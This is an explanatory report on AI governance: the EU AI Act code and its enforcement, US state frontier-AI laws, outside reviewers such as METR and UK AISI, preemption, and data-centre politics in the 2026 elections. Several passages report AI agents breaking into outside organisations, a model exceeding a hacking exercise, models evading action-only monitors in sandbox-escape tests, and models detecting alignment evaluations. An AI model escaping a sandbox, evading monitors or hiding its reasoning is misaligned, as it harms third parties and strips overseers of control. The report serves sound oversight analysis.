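Evidence about influence on AI policy is hard to find, since the people who know most about it usually have reasons to keep quiet. Kevin Wei and colleagues tried to get around this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by interviewing 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. They counted how many of the interviews mentioned each channel of influence:

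| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and similar direct pressure |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shaping research, for instance by funding it |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers learn about the technology |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers deferring to people they admire |
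| Media capture | 7 | Shaping news coverage |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The last concern resembles the European argument over whether attention to catastrophic risks had crowded out concern about discrimination. An investigation limited to lobbying records would probably miss some channels of influence. For example, a company gains influence before anyone drafts a rule if it persuades everyone to treat "innovation" as the main question.

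In the study, 15 of the 17 experts brought up agenda-setting, but that count doesn't measure how often companies succeed at it or how much policy changes as a result. The sample was small and not random, and people who agree to discuss regulatory capture may be more concerned about it than their colleagues. The experts also weren't describing Brussels, where the Commission writes the first draft of laws and campaign money matters less. The study is more useful as a checklist for investigators than as proof that capture occurred.

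In the European case, the lobbying papers are direct evidence of advocacy. The workshops whose minutes other participants could not read are direct evidence of an opportunity for information management. The investigation contains much less evidence on the other channels.

### The case for delegating anyway

Legislators who wanted to write the details themselves would have faced serious difficulties, starting with speed. The chairs took less than ten months from the first meeting to the final text, while the Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. A test Parliament specified in 2023 would probably have been obsolete before it became law. The Commission can also have the code revised without reopening the Act.

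Delegation also put technical questions to people with the expertise to answer them. Few legislators could say how to check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and if they had written that rule themselves, they would have depended even more on the companies. Thirteen independent specialists could at least tell when a company's technical objection was an excuse. The senators who questioned Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in 2023 had no comparable group to advise them.

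The strongest argument is that the chairs could not decide whatever they liked, because they were interpreting an Act that an elected parliament had passed. Members could therefore point to its wording when they protested. Few expert bodies of this kind have such a definite legal basis. Developers' duties come from the Act, so a weak code does not abolish them, and a court can decide what the Act requires if a company challenges a fine.

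The drafting was less open to challenge than the legal framework around it. Anyone could compare the published drafts, but outsiders could not trace a change to the meeting where someone had requested it. From the end of March to July 2025, the chairs worked on the final version in private. The code also requires little public disclosure. Developers send their safety reports to the AI Office and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

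Some of this would have been easy to fix. The Commission could have published the workshop minutes with trade secrets removed, briefly explained every major change between drafts, and named those who had requested it. It could also have sent openly political questions, such as the place of discrimination on the list, back to the Parliament for a vote. That would have taken some time, but the chairs missed the deadline anyway.

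### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for another year. Since August 2, 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's public release, it has been able to demand documents, test a model or have it tested, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

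Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 24. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most recipients were companies that did not already have informal contact with the Office. Such contact can solve problems quickly, but the public cannot tell what the Office asked for in those conversations or what it let pass.

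By then the Commission was dealing with a more urgent problem. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organizations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules.

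In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These requests are described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety. The Commission made them without waiting for complaints, unlike the city department in New York.

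The code still depends heavily on what companies report. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Researchers made the incident public on September 11. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) recounts that the Commission later acknowledged OpenAI had never filed the report the Act required. A regulator that learns of an incident from outsiders four months later cannot limit the damage as it happens.

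The AI Office has set up three channels of its own for reporting problems. Anyone can submit a complaint, companies that build products on a model can report its developer, and people who work with developers can pass on information confidentially. The confidential channel is likely to be the most useful for incidents during testing, because ordinary users cannot notice those.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. It is largely a product law that applies when a company places something on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. The Commission says developers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. If the duties instead begin only when a model reaches the market, the power to recall a model would be of little help against one that broke into a real company's computers but was never on sale.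 The chairs could not have settled this, because a code cannot extend the law it interprets. A court will have to rule on the exemption, or legislators will have to rewrite it.

Even where the Act clearly applies, someone has to check developers' answers. In an open letter in November, three policy organizations and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, where necessary, to fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked for the capacity to verify them, for example by checking how much computing power a company used. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September. But the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a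 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the Office already has the legal powers it needs and that the Commission must now give it the money, expertise and political backing to use them.

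## US state laws on frontier AI and the outside reviewers they rely on

Congress has passed no general law on the companies that train the most capable AI models, and no American regulator has a general power comparable to the European Commission's to order a developer to withdraw a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which require these companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. In practice, they therefore cover every major developer in the world.

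### From a ban on dangerous releases to a duty to disclose

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

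Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It called for companies to disclose more, insiders and outside researchers to be able to report problems safely, and the state to collect incident reports. It summed up this approach as "trust but verify". One of its cautionary examples was the tobacco industry, which kept its own research on the dangers of smoking from the public for decades.

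Wiener wrote much of this advice into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a "framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law omits the vetoed bill's ban on risky releases and the outside audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030.

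New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the fines and brought the text close to California's.

Illinois then brought the audits back with SB 315, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI supported the bill and industry trade groups opposed it.

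| Law | Published framework | Incident reports | Whistleblower protection | Outside audits | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Yes | 72 hours | Yes | Yearly from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeats |
| SB 53, California (January 2026) | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | None | $1 million per violation |
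| RAISE Act, New York (January 2027) | Yes | 72 hours | None of its own | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeats |
| SB 315, Illinois (January 2027) | Yes | 72 hours | Yes, with confidential reporting channels | Yearly from 2028 | $3 million |

SB 1047 would have let the state punish a developer for releasing a dangerous model. The three laws that passed mainly penalize developers for failing to publish, report or keep their commitments. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the requirements.

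Newsom objected to using size as a test, but all three laws, including California's, still use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceeded it in mid-2026, though analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the laws.

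### What the polls on SB 1047 measured

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each cited a poll to claim public backing. In July 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, asked Californians about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The question mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as opponents' fears for small and open-source developers. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it.

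Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, got the opposite result a few weeks later. Of 1,005 likely voters, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. They had just read that it would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill. In an earlier question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

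The American Prospect linked this poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. But few small startups could have spent $100 million training a model, so the fines described in the question would rarely have applied to the startups it mentioned.

In September, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new poll question with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who opposed SB 1047. The question described the bill's requirements and gave each side's main argument. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. A national YouGov poll publicized by Economic Security California Action, a group that backed the bill, found 80 percent support.

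The joint poll is the most trustworthy of these, because each author had a reason to stop the other from biasing the question. It suggests that most Californians who heard a fair description approved. But support was weaker than the 62 percent figure implies. When the pollsters gave more of each side's arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When they named prominent people on each side, such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton for the bill and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48 percent to 33. Because the questions differed, the drop doesn't cleanly measure how many people changed their minds, but it does suggest that many had not yet made up their minds.

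Answers about who should regulate AI depended just as much on wording. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent of people preferred federal policy and 25 percent preferred state policy. When the joint poll asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent wanted to leave it to the federal government.

"Public support" for a bill this unfamiliar means that people approved of a description they had just read. It doesn't show that they knew about the bill beforehand or would hold a veto against the governor. AIPI conceded that AI was less salient than other political issues. Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the joint poll.

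### Claims that someone else can check

The laws that followed require little technical knowledge from legislators or voters. Legislators do not have to know how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the developer writes down how it will test for that and what it will do about the result. Employees can compare the document with what they see at work, outside experts can criticize it, and the state attorney general can sue if the company breaks its promises. SB 53 also makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, penalties and checks of this kind make a self-interested speaker believable.

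The Illinois audit adds a check that doesn't depend on an employee taking a risk. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

But the Illinois audit tests whether a company has complied with its own framework, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A developer whose framework contains weak tests can pass by running them all on schedule. American privacy law rewarded vague promises in much the same way. Developers can also revise their frameworks. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for two of the dangers it tracks, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. Such updates may be sensible as the evidence changes, but the company being checked also decides how much risk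 is acceptable.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, although no law required these reviews. They are the best test of whether outsiders can check a developer's claims.

Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers models it had as of mid-July. One part considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe only if it were able to do serious damage unnoticed, were disposed to do so, and were not stopped by safeguards. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably catch most of what remained. It rated the overall risk as low. One limitation it listed was that models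 might recognize tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

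METR agreed with the conclusion but did not accept most of the argument for it. The part it did accept gets weaker as models become more capable.

The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. This is a strong argument for outside reviewers and a worrying sign for laws that rely mainly on publication.

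Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and could not inspect the systems it described. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR says the company's comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the review's conclusions.

METR had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review of a different risk, the possibility that Anthropic's models might automate research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from the models then available was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and the company's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Anthropic planned to correct the public version,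 so the review had some effect on what the company told the public.

### More access, more redactions

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people got company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company gave up any veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see that material and report their reasoned conclusions.

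The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have established this from the public report.

However, the public could not follow much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. It also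 warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

In October the reviewers saw fairly little and published all they wrote, while in November they saw far more but readers had to take more of it on trust. Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a company would show its reviewers less if it expected every document to become public. Deeper access therefore helps the public only if the public has good reason to trust the reviewer.

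METR also supplies information directly to legislators. Its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 at a hearing about AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Government evaluators and the limits of monitoring

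Two governments also test frontier models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has done so since November 2023. Its access can go well beyond what customers get. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with the usual protections against hacking switched off, to see what the model could do without them. But AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and it stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them. It hopes to help develop good practices that could later become formal standards.

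The American counterpart began as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements in August 2024 to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. AISI now lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner, apparently the same body. Mollenkamp reported that President Trump signed an executive order around the start of June 2026 setting up federal reviews of new frontier models. Those reviews are voluntary too, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how much computing power brings a model within their scope.

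These evaluators can get information and ask questions but cannot impose consequences. A developer that dislikes the findings can stop cooperating, though this might damage its reputation.

Their work is also getting harder. To catch misbehavior, developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 study based on 25 expert interviews, warned that such methods could degrade. By December, AISI had test results. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

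Models increasingly solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they got better at controlling what their written reasoning showed when asked to do so. When UK AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than older models did. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning. In 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use.

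The models in the escape tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do, not what they would do on their own. The finding still affects every step in the state laws. A company cannot report an incident within the required 72 hours or 15 days if its monitors don't detect it, and an auditor in Illinois may be able to confirm only that the monitors were running.

### Who checks the checkers

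In August 2026, AISI disclosed a serious failure of its own, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organizations during a hacking exercise. The institute had given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then, and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. AISI paused its riskiest tests. By October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work.

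AISI reported the incident itself, which reflects well on its honesty, though the incident reflects less well on its caution. AISI also answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament, while METR has no such line of accountability. METR's reviewers are unelected, and when they decide whether a risk is "low", they use technical knowledge but also judge how much uncertainty is tolerable.

The critic Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would disqualify many people with connections that close. Anthropic's chief executive,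 Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors have legal powers and banks cannot send them away.

Gyges is right about authority. The criticism about independence appeared in September, before METR published two reviews that contradicted or embarrassed Anthropic on important points. Reviewers who are friendly with a company can evidently still write harsh reviews. It is harder to know whether they would do so if the company's next release depended on the verdict, because METR has never had the power to block a release.

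Money creates a different set of pressures for each kind of reviewer:

- METR lives on donations and has refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. It could lose its access by offending a developer, but not a fee.
- British taxpayers fund AISI, so a government that wanted AI investment more than bad news could cut its budget.
- Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, as employers do under New York City's law on hiring software, with the same temptation for auditors to please the client.

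Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which has far more staff than METR but does business across the industry.

Few people can do this work. METR has assigned six to Anthropic. It worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot that assessed whether AI agents might operate beyond their developers' control. Illinois will need auditors for every covered developer from 2028, while AISI and the European AI Office compete for the same specialists. Many of these specialists trained at the companies they would examine, or beside people who did. As with Congress's technology fellows, a ban on these ties would leave very few candidates. A state could ease the problem by licensing auditors,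 choosing them itself and publishing their conflicts of interest, but it would have to start well before 2028.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The state laws might not last until the first audit in Illinois. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

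In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 59 percent of voters sided with the senators in opposing the provision. Common Sense Media is a children's advocacy group that campaigned against the provision, and the SB 1047 polls show why a single question shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, 50 percent of Republicans opposed the provision and 31 percent supported it, which may have helped Republican senators decide.

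President Trump tried another route in December 2025. By executive order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed Congress or the courts.

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most serious attempt at a compromise, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but leave state rules on how people use them in place, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In exchange, frontier developers would face federal reporting duties, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and possible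 civil penalties, according to *US Federal* by Samp, Tobey and colleagues.

Supporters of a single federal law argue on democratic as well as commercial grounds. A developer will not build a separate model for each state, so the strictest state can set terms for the whole country, even though voters elsewhere cannot remove its legislators. Federal agencies also have security clearances and intelligence that state governments lack. The commercial argument, that companies cannot comply with fifty different sets of rules, is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the three state laws share a core template. A developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will largely satisfy all three.

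Opponents reply that Congress has repeatedly tried to remove state rules without agreeing on anything to replace them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI. A commission of House Democrats also found it inadequate, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

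The June draft is much better than the 2025 moratorium because it would replace the state duties with federal ones, and because its override would expire, so Congress could correct a mistake without needing a majority to repeal the law. But three years is a long time in frontier AI, and states that had stopped building expertise would find it hard to start again. A federal audit requirement would also face the same shortage of auditors as Illinois's audit requirement.

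Developers have also been drafting bills. One by Anthropic leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Companies often write model legislation, but the state laws regulate Anthropic itself, and it had promised stronger outside scrutiny a few weeks earlier.

By late September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly have passed before the midterm elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The state laws therefore remain in force or on schedule. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 lapse, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress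 could produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

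## Data centers and the 2026 US midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, and most state governors and legislators. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that opposition to AI data centers had helped shape key races. AI companies train and run their models in very large data centers, which are warehouses full of computers. In dozens of towns, people could also vote directly on whether to allow data centers.

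### Knowledge, worry and priority

Most Americans have a weak grasp of how AI works. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center tested whether 11,004 adults could recognize AI in six everyday settings, such as spam filters and shopping recommendations. Only 30 percent got all six right. People have since become familiar with chatbots without learning much about them. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, asked 2,301 adults what ChatGPT does when asked a question. Forty-five percent thought it looked up an exact answer in a database, and 21 percent thought it followed a script. Only 28 percent knew that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned.

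Worry about AI is much more common than knowledge of it. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Pew poll, 63 percent said too fast. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

Yet when Gallup asked Americans in October 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 1 percent named technology. In an April ranking of 39 issues, AI came 29th, although no other issue was gaining importance faster.

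These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. Someone can say that AI is developing too fast without weighing it against rent or health care. Gallup offers no list, so respondents name AI only if it comes to mind unprompted and seems more important than every other problem. The format also misses some concern about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to software may answer "jobs". A politician deciding what to campaign on should therefore give more weight to Gallup's 1 percent than to Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but should also notice how fast the issue is rising.

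### From general worry to local dispute

People worried about AI in general have nobody obvious to complain to, but they can object to a specific data center because its developer usually needs permission from a local council, which must discuss the matter in public. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists residents' objections to data centers' water and electricity demand, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. By August 2026, angry residents were packing "once-sleepy municipal meetings" and local boards were rejecting a growing number of projects, according to *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (Levy, 2026).

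Public opinion quickly turned against local data centers in 2026. In August 2025, Americans were divided on whether they would accept a data center where they lived, according to Pluribus News. In a January 2026 Politico poll, 37 percent said they would support one within three miles of their home and 28 percent said they would oppose it. When Politico repeated the question in late August, 24 percent were in favor and 41 percent against. By October, 63 percent opposed a nearby AI data center and 13 percent supported one, according to a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

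Electricity bills were the most common complaint. A data center can push them up or down, as an invented example shows. Suppose a utility spends $500 million a year on its network and sells 5 million megawatt-hours, so each one carries $100 of network costs. A data center then buys another million. If the existing lines can cope, the same costs are spread over more sales:

500 / 6 ≈ $83 per megawatt-hour

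If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new lines and charges all its customers for them, the result is

700 / 6 ≈ $117 per megawatt-hour

A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would save about $167 in the first case and pay $167 more in the second. It couldn't tell the cause from its bill, because fuel prices or storm repairs could also have changed the total.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), an analysis of the election results and 145 polls, cites a University of Houston poll in which 76 percent of Texas voters thought a new local data center would raise their utility bill. In a national survey by the firm TrueDot, 23 percent named higher bills as their main worry about data centers, and 15 percent named harm from AI itself. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reached a somewhat different conclusion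 from an April poll, in which support depended most on whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live. The worry people mention first may therefore not be the one that decides their view.

The main argument for data centers is that they bring investment and tax revenue without adding many children to local schools. In OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), the head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce says that a data center under construction in his county will generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined.

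### One defeat in forty-seven

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn each rezoning.

Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states that day. Supporters of restricting data centers won 46 of them, with 73 percent of about 260,000 votes overall. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia, used a different count, in which they won 40 of 41. Those results included five complete bans and twelve partial ones, but nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

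Voters were much more willing to block specific projects than to adopt general rules. The restrictive side averaged 79 percent in votes on specific projects, but only 51 percent on five measures that set rules for large developments without mentioning data centers. Its only defeat was on one of these measures, in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Much of the difference may be because these measures didn't mention data centers. Even so, it is a problem for anyone who hopes that anger about data centers will become support for lasting oversight, because towns get information about the next project through reviews and hearings.

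### Where the 56 percent came from

According to some headlines after the election, 56 percent of voters had cited AI. One was *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), the privacy group EPIC's repost of a Tech Insider article, which did not name the pollster or give the question. The figure matches NBC News's exit poll. NBC asked voters how much "AI and data centers" had mattered to their vote for Congress, and 23 percent said they were a crucial factor and 33 percent a major one.

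The number is real, but the headline exaggerates it. The question combined AI with data centers, so voters who cared only about a data center proposed nearby counted as citing AI. Voters could also rate as many issues important as they liked. Ninety percent gave government corruption one of the top two ratings, "crucial" or "major", as did 89 percent for the cost of living, 74 percent for the war in Iran and 73 percent for immigration enforcement. With AI and data centers included, the shares add up to 382 percent, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues crucial or major.

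CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because the major US networks have long shared exit-poll interviews.

TrueDot tested the effect of wording in late October by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes got the follow-up question. People can easily answer no to the second version, whereas the first encourages them to report at least some influence.

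| Who asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | How big a factor were AI and data centers? | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How big a factor were AI data centers? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, half the sample | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, other half | Did those positions influence your vote at all? | 33% yes |
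| TrueDot | Which issue was most important in your vote? | 3% data centers |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had an interest in a low number. But both halves of the sample answered the same pollster in the same week, so OpenAI's sponsorship does not easily explain the 24-point gap between them. The 3 percent figure is also plausible, because an NBC poll in October found that 3 percent of voters considered AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

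Between a quarter and a third of voters probably gave data centers significant weight, and very few ranked them as their top issue. That is still a large change for an issue that Reason describes as practically nonexistent a year earlier.

### Data centers or a Democratic year?

Candidates who campaigned against data centers did well. Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long controlled, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points.

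But Democrats did well almost everywhere. By November 5 they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy. A swing this broad would have elected many opponents of data centers even if voters had not cared about the issue.

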